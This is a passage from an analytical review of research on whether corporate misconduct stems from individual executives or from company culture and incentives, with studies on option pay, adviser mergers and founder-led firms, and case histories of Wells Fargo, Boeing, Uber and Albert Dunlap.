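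The tendency was very small. A company whose culture score was one standard deviation higher appointed a chief executive who scored just under one point higher on a 100-point scale. Even with other company characteristics included, the model explained less than 1 percent of the differences between new chief executives. Boards may well look for people who fit, but this measure captures hardly any of that search.

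The evidence that people who don't fit leave sooner was slightly better. The researchers examined 1,952 cases in which a chief executive died, fell ill or retired, and compared the successor's uncertainty score with the predecessor's. The successor was about 2 percentage points more likely to leave within three years for every quarter of the ranking that separated the two. A study of 1.8 million immigrant employees, which used the values common in each person's country of origin, found a similar pattern.

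A culture can also change the people who join it. To test this, Li and colleagues studied about 320 new chief executives who had spent at least three years as an executive elsewhere. When the previous employer had a strong culture, the new company's product safety and quality ratings improved after the executive arrived. Its discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments beyond what is normal for the industry, also fell. Researchers often treat these accruals as a sign that managers are manipulating earnings.

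The statistical evidence for both changes is modest, but they complicate the claim that chief executives hardly matter. An executive can apparently bring something to a new company that affects its products and accounts, even if its managers keep talking the same way. In these cases the person effect would come partly from an earlier employer, as it could for brokers.

### Culture inferred from surnames

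*Corruption culture and corporate misconduct* (Liu, 2016) provides the most direct evidence that culture causes misconduct. Liu used the cultural backgrounds of a company's key insiders to measure its "corruption culture", meaning its general attitude toward opportunistic behavior. Like Li and colleagues, Liu traced insiders' ancestry by matching surnames to old census records. Liu counted insiders as more tolerant of corruption if people in their ancestral country were more tolerant of it.

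Companies with a high corruption culture were more likely to manipulate earnings, commit accounting fraud and backdate stock options, and their insiders were more likely to profit from inside information. Liu found evidence that a company's culture both affects who works there and makes them behave worse than they would elsewhere.

There are good reasons to doubt the measure. A surname reflects only one line of descent, often from an ancestor who emigrated a century ago, and people who emigrate may differ from those who stay. An American called Miller may descend from English millers or from Germans called Müller who changed the spelling. In Li and colleagues' data, the average surname appeared among immigrants from 13 countries. They assigned a surname to one country if more than half of the people with that name came from there, while Liu required 75 percent. Even when the country is right,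 the average attitude there is a poor guide to any one person's attitude.

If these errors were random, they would mostly hide a real relationship, so they are unlikely to explain Liu's results by themselves. But surnames are also related to where people live, what schools they attend and which industries they enter, and any of these differences might affect misconduct and could explain the results. Investigators may also look harder at executives from some backgrounds, which would raise their recorded misconduct even if they behaved no differently.

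The measure is also odd for separating apples from barrels, because it describes a company's culture entirely by the people in it. If the insiders left, their replacements' surnames would change the company's measured culture, even if everyone kept working as before. Li and colleagues similarly criticize earlier studies, but use surnames themselves to study founders and the selection of chief executives. A board or regulator could not fairly use the method, whatever its value in research, because judging people by their surnames is discrimination by national origin.

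### Whether companies reoffend

The third study in Assadi's thesis ignored culture and checked whether brokerage firms that had broken the rules did so again. It covered 648 firms between 1990 and 2004 and counted the cases in which arbitrators ordered a firm to pay a customer. It tested whether firms learn from the cost and embarrassment of losing or whether their bad habits become routine.

In Assadi's preferred models, each past loss predicted 0.6 percent more losses in a later year. A firm with 100 past losses would have a predicted rate about 80 percent higher than an otherwise similar firm with none, and one firm had accumulated 442. The link weakened as more time passed since the last loss, which Assadi interpreted as evidence that firms can escape the cycle.

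When Assadi compared each firm only with itself, the result reversed, and each past loss predicted 0.4 percent fewer later ones. This would make sense if some firms always had more misconduct than others but did not get worse with each offence, which fits the bad-barrel explanation quite well. Assadi considers this result less reliable because the method discards the 73 percent of firms whose number of losses never varied. Such models can also produce a negative link by chance, since an unusually bad year raises a firm's total and more normal years usually follow.

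The finding about time is even less secure. In the models, each additional year since a firm's last loss reduced the expected number of new losses by more than 99 percent, which is hard to believe. This is probably because the count of years returned to zero whenever a firm lost a case, so a firm with a positive count would, by definition, have had no losses that year.

The study also leaves out settled claims, so a firm that began paying customers to drop their cases would seem to have reformed. It supports the claim that some firms have more misconduct than others for years, as Egan and colleagues also found, but it doesn't support a precise estimate of how one offence affects the next.

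Banks offer a cleaner test of whether something in a company lasts when its chief executive changes, though the test measures losses, not misconduct. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) compared how American banks fared in 1998 and in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The 1998 crisis started when Russia defaulted on its debt. Within two months, the stock-market values of banks such as Citigroup and Chase Manhattan fell by about half, according to *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*, a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organization.

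Banks whose shares did worse in the 1998 crisis did worse again in the crisis about ten years later and were more likely to fail. A bank's record from 1998 was as important a predictor as how heavily it had borrowed before the second crisis. Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain the result.

The banks that did badly both times tended to grow faster, borrow more and depend more on short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) attributes the pattern to a lasting risk culture, a lasting business model, or both. The difference matters to a new leader, who can choose to use more long-term funding but can't order traders to have a more cautious temperament. It matters less for prediction. A supervisor in 2006 would have been wrong to ignore a bank's 1998 losses just because the bank had a new leader.

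### A new chief executive and the company's standing

Companies often replace the chief executive after a scandal to show that they have changed. *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, a working paper by Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010), examined whether investors believe them. It compared 141 companies that had corrected their published accounts more than once with similar companies that had done so only once. The corrections came from a government list that left out routine changes but included both fraud and some honest mistakes.

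The researchers measured how each company's shares performed against the market over the four days around an announcement. Shares fell an average of 5.3 percent after a first correction and about 2 percent after later ones. If the company had recently appointed a chief executive from outside, its return was 4.8 percentage points higher than if it had kept the old one. Promoting an insider had no detectable effect.

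Moore and colleagues argue that disgrace passes from the company to the person who leaves. They also suggest that investors may see a correction under an outsider as part of a clean-up. That could be reasonable, because a new chief executive with no reason to protect the old accounts is more likely to search them for errors and report any they find.

In either case, the study measured the company's standing with investors, not whether companies that hired outsiders then kept more honest accounts. Li and colleagues found that a company's culture score shifts only slightly under an outsider and returns to its old level from the second year, so investors may be rewarding a change that doesn't last. If repeat offences also cost a company less than the first, as these results suggest, the stock market puts less pressure on repeat offenders, which need it most.

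### Why chief executives seem to matter for violations but not for culture

Li and colleagues attribute 13 percent of the explained variation in culture to chief executives, or 1 percent at companies with movers, whereas Kutter's thesis attributes 55.79 percent to them for the number of federal violations. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers measured and how they divided the explained variation between chief executives and other factors.

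A chief executive can cut the maintenance budget in the first month, and safety violations may follow within a year. The way managers talk and treat one another probably changes more slowly. *Set in Stone* shows that the share of variation attributed to chief executives depends on the outcome measured. With the same method and companies, they accounted for 45 percent of the explained variation in capital spending and 35 percent in sales.

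The difference in denominators explains less of the gap. Chief executives account for 13 percent of the variation that the model of culture explains. Because the model explains about three-quarters of all variation, their share of the total is about 10 percent, still far below the 45 percent for the number of violations.

How the overlap is treated matters more. In the full sample, companies alone explain 61 percent of the variation in culture, chief executives alone explain 60 percent, and both together explain 74 percent. Of those 74 points, 47 could be attributed to either, because most of these chief executives ran only one company. The chief executives' share of the explained variation is 18 percent if all of the overlap is attributed to companies, and 81 percent if it is all attributed to chief executives. The published split is close to the 18 percent end, and Kutter's figure for violations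 would fall between the two.

Companies whose chief executives moved between companies provide better evidence that culture stays with the company. In this sample, adding the chief executive to a model that already includes the company explains only 1 point more of the variation in culture, while doing the reverse explains 15 points more. But the sample has only 122 companies, and Kutter reports no equivalent figures for violations.

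It is fairer to compare how much chief executives add after companies have received all the credit they can. For culture in the full sample, they add 13 points. For misreported accounts, Kutter and Weiß found an increase of 11.7 points when they split each company's history by chief executive. By this test, changes of chief executive matter about as much for misreporting as for culture, although the headline percentages are very different. Both increases may exaggerate the leaders' influence, because the warning by Fee and colleagues about outcomes that change slowly applies to both.

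Even a correct estimate for culture would not show how much leaders affect misconduct. A company can talk about quality and respect in the same way for decades while one chief executive pays for safety inspections and the next cancels them.

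## What happens when incentives or owners change and the people stay

A chief executive who cancels safety inspections may be careless by nature or responding to how the board sets his pay. Comparing him with his successor can't show which, because a new leader usually arrives with a new contract. A more informative test changes the contract, or the company's owner, and keeps the same people. If their conduct then changes, lasting traits cannot be the whole cause.

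In practice, a company's workforce never stays entirely the same. A pay scheme attracts some executives and puts others off, and acquisitions lead to dismissals. Research on financial advisers handles this problem better than research on executive pay, because advisers' individual records show who stayed and who left.

### Pay that rewards a volatile share price

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy at $100. If the share price is equally likely to end at $90 or $110, the option will be worth nothing or $10, an average of $5. If the price is equally likely to end at $70 or $130, the average share price is still $100, but the option is worth $15 on average. Larger swings help the chief executive, who gains when the price rises but doesn't have to use the option when it falls.

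Researchers measure the strength of this incentive by vega, the amount a chief executive's holdings gain when the volatility of the share price rises by one percentage point. Vega averaged about $107,000 in the third study in Kutter's thesis.

Skimping on safety is this kind of gamble, because it saves money in most years but occasionally leads to an accident or a fine. In *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) tested whether companies break more workplace rules when their chief executives have more vega. They studied 1,916 American public companies from 2000 to 2018, using the same database of federal penalties as Kutter but counting only offences against employees, such as unsafe conditions and unpaid wages.

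When a chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent higher penalties. A version of the model designed for counts implies about 8 percent more violations. These effects are small. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so 6.7 percent more is about one extra violation every 37 years. One standard deviation is also a big difference in pay. The researchers measured vega on a logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation higher means almost five times as much of the incentive.

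This result is an association. Chircop and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between companies, but they did not do the same for chief executives. A company that raises its option pay may have recently hired a bolder leader. They accounted for chief executives' age and time at the company, and in a further check for their ability, but these do not measure a person's appetite for risk.

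### A change in the accounting rules

To get better evidence of causation, Chircop and colleagues used an accounting rule that changed option pay at many companies at once. Until 2005, American companies could report the cost of options in the notes to their accounts without deducting it from profit. A new standard then required them to deduct it, and many companies cut back on options. Companies had to adopt the standard regardless of their safety record or their chief executive's character.

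From 2002–2004 to 2006–2008, violations at the third of companies that had relied most on options fell relative to those at the third that had relied least. Violations in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

The estimate implies about 0.07 fewer violations per company per year, roughly a third of the first group's average. That is suspiciously large, given that a fivefold difference in vega was associated with only 6.7 percent more violations in the main analysis. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The groups also differed greatly, with more than four times as many violations at the companies that relied least on options. The groups may have diverged after 2005 for other reasons, and some companies must have changed chief executives during those years.

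The test is therefore modest evidence that option pay causes violations. Chircop and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of the same rule disagree about whether the fall in option pay made companies more cautious in other ways, such as in how they invest and borrow.

They also tried to find out how a chief executive's pay could affect a factory floor. Sales targets like those at Wells Fargo put pressure on branch staff directly, but vega affects only the chief executive, who has to change something that reaches the workers. The link between vega and violations was stronger at companies that had cut their overheads per employee, laid off more staff or increased the output expected of each worker. It was weaker where board members were less busy and so had more time to supervise. Overheads are a rough measure of safety spending, which companies do not report separately, but the pattern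 is what one would expect if chief executives were saving money in ways that harmed employees.

Pressure to meet a profit forecast may have a similar effect. Chircop and colleagues cite research by Caskey and Ozel, who found that companies that just met or beat analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. A company can move between these groups from one year to the next without replacing anyone.

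### Twenty-five years of fines

Bouwmeester and Matthaei (2026), in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, examined a wider range of offences, including environmental, consumer and competition cases. Their data cover 684 American companies that regulators had fined at least once since 2000. They measured the percentage of executives' pay that came from shares and options. The average was 84 percent.

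They report that raising this share by a fifth, for example from 40 to 48 percent of pay, is associated with 16.5 percent more fines. But if they transformed the pay data as they describe, the coefficient they cite seems to imply an increase of less than 10 percent.

A more serious problem is that the link nearly disappears when the model accounts for changes that affected all companies in the same year. The coefficient drops from 0.504 to 0.105 and is no longer statistically significant. Equity pay became more common over the period, so any general rise in fines, perhaps from stricter enforcement, could produce the original result even if equity pay had no effect. Bouwmeester and Matthaei reply that the adjustment may also remove a real effect, because equity pay rose at most companies at the same time. That is possible, but if so, their data can't distinguish an effect of equity pay from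 a general trend.

Bouwmeester and Matthaei also found that companies had more fines when their executives' wealth depended more on the share price, a measure known as delta, and this result holds after the adjustment. Chircop and colleagues, by contrast, found that vega mattered and delta did not. The two incentives tend to occur together, and Bouwmeester and Matthaei did not separate them, so the link they found with delta may partly reflect vega. Both studies suggest that equity pay is associated with more violations, but their findings differ on which feature of it is responsible.

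### How much depends on the choice of measure

Kutter's third study shows how easily results about equity pay can change with the choice of measures. Some earlier researchers had found that such pay makes misleading accounts more likely, some that it makes them less likely, and others that it has no effect. Kutter examined 2,632 American companies from 1995 to 2016 and repeated the analysis with different but equally reasonable measures. For example, company size can mean total assets or stock-market value, and researchers can record incentives in dollars or as logarithms.

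Kutter tracked the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| What Kutter changed | Average change in t-statistic | Largest change | Average change for misstated accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of company size | 0.55 | 4.97 | about 0.2 |
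| Measure of incentives | 1.46 | 7.81 | about 1.0 |
| Measure of the outcome | 2.42 | 11.25 | 1.1 |

In simulations that Kutter cites, replacing one randomly generated variable with another changed the t-statistic by an average of 1.13. Switching between dollars and logarithms changed it by more, on average.

Kutter reproduced most of the earlier researchers' results using their measures. The main exception was the finding that vega makes misstated accounts more likely. Chircop and colleagues cite that finding as a reason to expect that vega also makes workplace violations more likely.

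Kutter studied accounts, not workplace safety, so the figures in the table do not transfer directly. Results were steadier for misstated accounts than for subtler signs of manipulation, probably because an outside party or a formal correction establishes that a misstatement occurred. Workplace violations are similar in this respect. But the main result of Chircop and colleagues is weak, with a t-statistic of 2.04 for the number of violations and 1.69 for penalties. In their own checks on the number of violations, the t-statistic stayed between about 1.9 and 2.3. The association is consistently positive, but another reasonable choice of measure might make it statistically insignificant.

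These findings may apply poorly to AI developers run by their founders, even though neglecting worker safety resembles skipping a promised test. A founder's wealth often comes from a large block of shares rather than options, so it has a high delta but not necessarily a high vega. When a developer goes public, its leaders may stay, but their wealth becomes tied to a daily share price. The research gives a reason to watch for a change in conduct then, but it can't be used to predict how large the change will be.

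### New owners, same advisers

Financial advisers provide a better test, because public records track each adviser through a change of owner. *Private Equity and Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Sheen, Wu and Yuan, 2022) examines advisory firms bought by private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit. It estimates that a buyout raised the percentage of a firm's advisers who committed misconduct by 147 percent. The rate rose from about 40 percent of the industry average before the buyouts to about the average afterwards.

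Most of this increase came from individual advisers behaving differently over time rather than from changes in who worked at the firm. People who had behaved unusually well under one owner behaved no better than average under another, so their good records had depended partly on their employer. The effect is far larger than any in the research on executive pay, although few advisers offend. If the industry average is the 0.6 percent a year that Egan and colleagues found among everyone registered with FINRA, the increase is from about 2 or 3 advisers per 1,000 to 6.

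However, the buyers chose which firms to buy, so the estimate is less reliable than one from an experiment. If a firm had few complaints before its sale partly through luck, its complaint rate would probably have risen even without the sale. A buyout can also change managers, pay and products at once, so even if new ownership had a real effect, the estimate would not show which of these changes caused it.

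Mergers can also change an adviser's colleagues. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) compared advisers within the same merged firm whose new co-workers had different records. Advisers were more likely to commit fraud if their new co-workers had a history of it, even after accounting for the advisers' own records and those of their previous colleagues. A check that assigned advisers to the merged firm's branches at random 5,000 times supported this result.

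This is probably the strongest causal evidence among these studies, because few advisers can choose whom a merger brings into their office. It fits the original meaning of the proverb, in which one bad apple spoils the others. The advisers' conduct depended on their workplace, and specifically on the new colleagues in it. Colleagues may influence each other only for the worse, since a later version of the research found no sign that well-behaved colleagues improve anyone's conduct.

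### Why misconduct fell after mergers

A change of owner can also reduce misconduct. In *Misconduct Synergies*, Tookes and Yimfor (2021) studied 419 mergers of American investment advisory firms between 2004 and 2020. New disclosures in employees' BrokerCheck records fell by 25 to 34 percent after a merger, depending on the types counted, and also fell relative to similar pairs of firms that had not merged. The estimate is 17 to 22 percent in the paper's 2025 version and 28 to 37 percent in another version.

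The fall in misconduct came mainly from departures. Before a merger, employees of the acquired firm who had committed misconduct were not significantly more likely to leave than their colleagues, but afterwards they were. The new owners were apparently stricter about whom they kept. This supports both explanations, because the firm improved by losing particular people, but only after its policy toward them changed.

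Tookes and Yimfor also calculated what would have happened if nobody had left. They followed the employees who moved to other firms in the industry and added their later misconduct to that of the employees who stayed. The total was flat or rising. The calculation does not separate the two groups, but the conduct of those who stayed can have improved substantially only if those who left behaved worse at their new firms.

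The calculation assumes that people who left would have committed the same misconduct if they had stayed, as the bad-apple explanation predicts. But Egan and colleagues found that offenders tend to move to firms with more offenders, where the new surroundings may have made them worse. If so, the merger might have prevented some misconduct at one firm and caused some at another.

Many of the employees who left with poor records kept working as advisers. A regulator that counts disclosures firm by firm would see an improvement at the merged company, even if the industry's customers as a whole were no safer.

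## Case histories of replaced leaders and of executives who moved on

Large studies can measure how often conduct changes after a leader leaves, but case histories show more about how a company reforms or why it fails to. At Wells Fargo and Boeing, serious failures continued for years under new chief executives, and Uber's new leader found its culture slow to change. By contrast, trouble seems to have followed Albert Dunlap, who was accused of false accounting at two companies twenty years apart.

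### Wells Fargo

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo settled charges that its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. It had already fired about 5,300 people over five years for breaking its sales rules. Four of the bank's directors and an outside law firm investigated, and their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) explains why the firings achieved so little.

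The heads of the retail bank set sales goals that they expected only half of its regions to meet. Managers ranked employees against one another, and those who fell short risked a bad review or dismissal. Some employees secretly moved money from a customer's existing account into a new one so that the customer would appear to be using it.

In 2004 an internal investigator warned that cases of manipulated sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Dismissals had risen about as fast, from 21 to a projected 223. The bank trained staff and punished offenders but kept its sales goals. Allegations rose from 288 in the spring of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled.

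Few real companies have come closer to testing the bad-apple explanation by replacing their staff. The retail bank fired about 1 percent of its employees each year for these offences, and at least 30 percent left each year for all reasons, yet the misconduct continued among their replacements. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took the 1 percent as proof that nearly everyone behaved well. The directors replied that the figure included only people the bank had caught, and that firing 1 percent every year adds up to much more than 1 percent of staff over time.

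Misconduct fell once the pressure eased. The goals grew more slowly from 2013, and allegations dropped to 958 a quarter by early 2016. Customers put money into fewer than 80 percent of new accounts in 2012 and more than 95 percent by 2016. The change in goals may not explain all of the improvement, because the bank also policed sales more closely after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in 2013. The bank abolished the goals only after the 2016 settlements.

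Individual managers also made a difference. Shelley Freeman, who put heavy pressure on her staff to sell, ran the Los Angeles region until 2009. Until she left, customers there put money into a smaller share of their new accounts than the bank's customers overall, and after she left, their share was larger than the bank's. In Florida, where Freeman went next, the share had fallen to about 71 percent by September 2012, compared with 77 percent across the retail bank. Freeman seems to have lowered the share in both regions, but Florida's may already have been low when she arrived, because the bank had recently merged with Wachovia, which had many branches there. Freeman also changed her mind, and wrote in 2012 that she regretted her emphasis on rankings.

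In Arizona, Pam Conboy took her region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. Some of her district managers taught branches to sell customers several accounts on the same day by inventing reasons to need them. The bank held her up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods, so it is hard to separate her influence from the company's.

Stumpf resigned in October 2016. His successor, Timothy Sloan, had worked at the bank for 29 years and promised to follow largely the same strategy. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

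According to *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff, Wells Fargo was no closer to complying with regulators' orders when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over. It had missed deadlines and submitted incomplete plans. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), by the committee's Democratic majority staff, similarly found that a year after Sloan left, the bank had not fully satisfied any of five federal orders from 2016 and 2018. The board had nevertheless given him a $2 million bonus for 2018.

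Several more scandals emerged while Sloan was in charge, but at least some of the misconduct was old. In July 2017 it came out that the bank had charged customers for car insurance they did not need. Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026) traces the policy to 2005. The bank acknowledged that the extra cost might have contributed to at least 27,000 customers losing their cars. If we date scandals by when they surfaced, we blame Sloan for a practice that began eleven years before he took over. However, the bank's failure to satisfy the regulators did happen while he was in charge.

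The bank's standing improved slowly under Charles Scharf, whom the board hired from outside in 2019. Regulators issued further orders in 2021 and 2022 (Basil, 2025, *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*), though the dates of these orders do not establish whether the conduct was new. The Federal Reserve ended its limit on the bank's growth in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025, *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*). It ended the rest of its 2018 action in March 2026, more than nine years after Stumpf left (Federal Reserve, 2026). One public enforcement action was still in force, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

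The growth limit explains the bank's improvement as well as the arrival of an outsider does, because it made every year of delay expensive. Sloan worked under the limit for only about a year, so his failure is not much evidence against this explanation. Regulators also closed several orders in early 2025, soon after a new administration took office, and a more lenient attitude may account for some of the timing.

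### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) describes how two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system on the aircraft. Boeing wanted the FAA to let airlines train pilots on a computer, since simulator training would have made the aircraft less attractive to buyers. One pilot wrote in 2014 that he would be blamed for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars if it lost the cheaper training. He left in July 2018, and the deception continued under his replacement, who was already part of it.

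Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. His successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the board since 2009. In January 2021 prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years, including running a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that workers had opened the panel during assembly and closed it without the bolts that hold it in place, and that Boeing had no record of the work.

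In May the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told a judge by letter that Boeing had breached the settlement. The letter did not mention the panel (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024), but the reasons prosecutors gave in July describe the same kind of failure. When workers missed a step or did it badly, they had to correct it later, sometimes by removing and reinstalling parts. Boeing's own safety reviews between 2021 and 2023 found that this out-of-order work could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives prioritized keeping aircraft moving through the factories. Boeing also received numerous reports that workers were breaking its rules on recording the removal of parts, a problem the FAA had repeatedly acted on since 2019.

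These failures were new, not earlier misconduct that surfaced late. Boeing disclosed in April 2024 that, during the settlement period, employees at its South Carolina factory had stamped unfinished work on the 787 as complete. But those employees did not understand the stamping rules, so poor training is a better explanation than dishonesty.

Boeing did change in other ways. It had no central compliance department when the pilots deceived the FAA, and it appointed its first global chief compliance officer in May 2020. It also trained staff to be open with regulators. These changes concentrated on the failure that got it prosecuted. The prosecutors gave Boeing credit for them but concluded that it had not extended enough of its anti-fraud controls to the factories.

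The bad-barrel explanation fits this history well, but Calhoun was a director while Boeing developed the 737 MAX, so his appointment was not a complete change of leadership. Industry pressure is another possible cause. Boeing designed the aircraft to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus model, and it still had to deliver aircraft quickly after its executives changed. But Airbus faced the same competition without a similar series of failures, so competition alone probably does not explain Boeing's.

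Boeing replaced Calhoun with an outsider, Kelly Ortberg, in August 2024. The FAA had limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month after the panel failure, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The increase suggests improvement, but it came almost six years after Muilenburg's dismissal. No court tested the finding of a breach. The judge rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024, and a later settlement ended the prosecution without a conviction.

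### Uber after its founder

Travis Kalanick, a founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 under pressure from investors. There had been a growing number of reports of sexual harassment, angry drivers and fights with regulators. His replacement, Dara Khosrowshahi, came from the travel company Expedia.

According to The Logic, within a year Khosrowshahi had reduced the voting rights of Kalanick and other early investors, rewritten Uber's stated values and stopped forcing employees to take sexual misconduct cases to confidential arbitration.

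Uber also became more cooperative with regulators. London had cancelled its licence in September 2017, partly because the company had failed to report sexual assaults (Fortune, 2018). A court granted Uber a conditional licence the following June. The city's licensing director welcomed an operator that was now "asking permission rather than seeking forgiveness".

The culture was harder to change. Khosrowshahi told SmartCompany that a culture "cannot change in a matter of months", and Li and colleagues note that after a year he admitted progress was far slower than he had hoped. The head of human resources left after an investigation into how she had handled complaints of racial discrimination. The chief operating officer, Barney Harford, faced allegations of insensitive remarks about women and minorities, but Khosrowshahi had hired him from outside, so those allegations are poor evidence that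 Kalanick's culture had persisted.

Before Uber sold shares to the public in 2019, it warned investors that its culture was still a risk. The warning is also weak evidence, because lawyers write such statements broadly to protect a company from lawsuits.

Some of the bad news that came out under Khosrowshahi was about events from his predecessor's time. Marinova (2018), in *Uber CEO on Gender Discrimination Investigation*, describes Khosrowshahi's apology after he revealed that Uber had kept quiet about a 2016 hack. If anything, the disclosure was a sign of improvement.

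In November 2019 London refused to renew Uber's licence because of a new problem. Unauthorised drivers had used other drivers' accounts for at least 14,000 trips. This failure came from weak controls, whereas Uber under Kalanick had often defied regulators openly. Uber won the licence back in September 2020, three years after first losing it.

The slow change is consistent with a founding imprint, but Kalanick stayed on the board until the end of 2019, so his continuing influence could also explain part of it. The improvement may not have been due to the new leader in particular, since any chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public would have had good reason to improve relations with regulators.

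### Albert Dunlap at Nitec and Sunbeam

Albert Dunlap became famous in the 1990s for cutting jobs at troubled companies. He reportedly made $100 million, mostly in shares, from his time at Scott Paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sunbeam Gives the Ax to CEO 'Chainsaw Al'*. The appliance maker Sunbeam appointed him chief executive in July 1996. The Wall Street Transcript's *Albert J. Dunlap*, a biography from that time, credits him with eight successful turnarounds before Sunbeam.

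Sunbeam's board fired Dunlap less than two years later, saying it had lost confidence in him (CNNfn, *'Chainsaw Al' axed*, 1998). In May 2001 the SEC sued him, four other former officers and an auditor over what it called a massive financial fraud (SEC, 2001). Dunlap settled without admitting or denying the allegations. He accepted a permanent ban on serving as a company officer, according to the SEC's *Albert Dunlap et al*.

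Two months after the SEC sued, the *New York Times* reported an episode that Dunlap had hidden from later employers, which CNNfn's *Dunlap's missing years* (2001) summarises. Nitec, a paper company, fired him as president in 1976, and its owner then accused him of inventing sales, overstating inventory and covering up a $5.5 million loss. If the accusation was true, his misconduct at Nitec became public 25 years late, and the fraud at Sunbeam was a separate, later offence.

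Dunlap was accused at two companies in different industries, twenty years apart, which favors the bad-apple explanation. But he ran several other companies in between, and two accusations in a long career are weaker evidence than two accusations in two jobs. Reporters also had a special reason to investigate his past after the Sunbeam scandal. Nobody searches the 1970s records of executives who stay out of trouble, so we can't say how many of them faced similar accusations.

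A match effect explains the Sunbeam case about equally well. The board wanted a rapid recovery and chose Dunlap, who was famous for fast turnarounds. He may have been willing to falsify accounts only where owners expected quick results, and another executive might have cheated under the same expectations.

The case shows one way a person can carry a risk to a new employer. Dunlap left Nitec off his employment record, so Sunbeam's directors had no chance to ask about it before they hired him.

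### Time lags and famous cases

Case histories are most useful for showing how long reform can take. Li and colleagues followed culture scores for three years after an accounting fraud came to light. A study of Wells Fargo covering the same length of time would have ended in 2019, before the bank had satisfied any of the five orders, and missed the later improvement. Three years is also too short to judge a reform a success, since Boeing's panel failure came four years after Calhoun took over.

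The cases cannot show how often companies offend again after replacing their leaders, because people choose famous cases for their drama. Suppose 100 companies dismiss a chief executive after a scandal and 10 of them offend again. Congress may investigate a few of the 10, but hardly anyone will write about the other 90, so someone who read only these histories would conclude that dismissals almost never work.

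Executives who leave a company after a scandal and cause no trouble at the next one also attract little attention, except in studies such as Ertimur's of outside directors.

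## Why founder-led companies are hard to classify

At Uber, outsiders could compare Dara Khosrowshahi with the founder he replaced. But a founder who has run a company since it began is the only chief executive it has had, and has usually never run another company, so nobody can tell whether the founder or the company is responsible for its record. Comparing founder-led companies with other companies is of limited help. Founder-led companies seem to keep slightly better accounts on average, but the American stock-market regulator investigates them more often, and their founders are more likely to keep their jobs after an accounting scandal.

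### Two opposite explanations of one record

Suppose that an average company under an average chief executive commits 2 violations a year, while a company that has only ever had its founder in charge commits 8. The two-way model that researchers applied to brokers would have to divide the 6 extra violations between the founder and the company. Two of the possible answers are:

| Founder effect | Company effect | Violations now | Violations under an average successor | Violations at an average company the founder runs next |
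|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Both lines fit the record perfectly, and so does any other pair of numbers that adds up to 6. The founder effect could even be −2 and the company effect 8, meaning the company would behave worse under anyone else.

Another twenty years of records would measure the combined effect of founder and company more precisely, but would not help separate the two. Better statistics cannot separate them either. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) proposes a method for samples in which few people change companies, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. If nobody changed companies, the split would depend entirely on the method's assumptions.

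The split affects a forecast only when the founder leaves or takes over another company. For the same company under the same founder, both lines of the table give 8.

Even correctly separating the effects of people from the effects of companies would not show who was to blame, because a founder's lasting influence on the company counts as a company effect.

### What partly separates founders from their companies

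Some founders run more than one company. If violations are common at both, and the companies are in different industries, the founder is the more likely cause. But the founder usually built the second company too, perhaps with the same deputies and the same bonus scheme, so the comparison does not show how that person would behave in a company someone else had built. Such founders are also rare. In *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023) found that founders were in charge in 31 percent of company-years in the S&P 1500, while chief executives who had previously founded another company accounted for only about 2 percent.

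When a founder leaves, researchers can compare the company under its founder with the same company under a successor. *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020) examined lawsuits against American public companies over matters such as patents, competition, pollution and injuries. Companies were less likely to face such a lawsuit under their founder than after the founder handed over to someone else.

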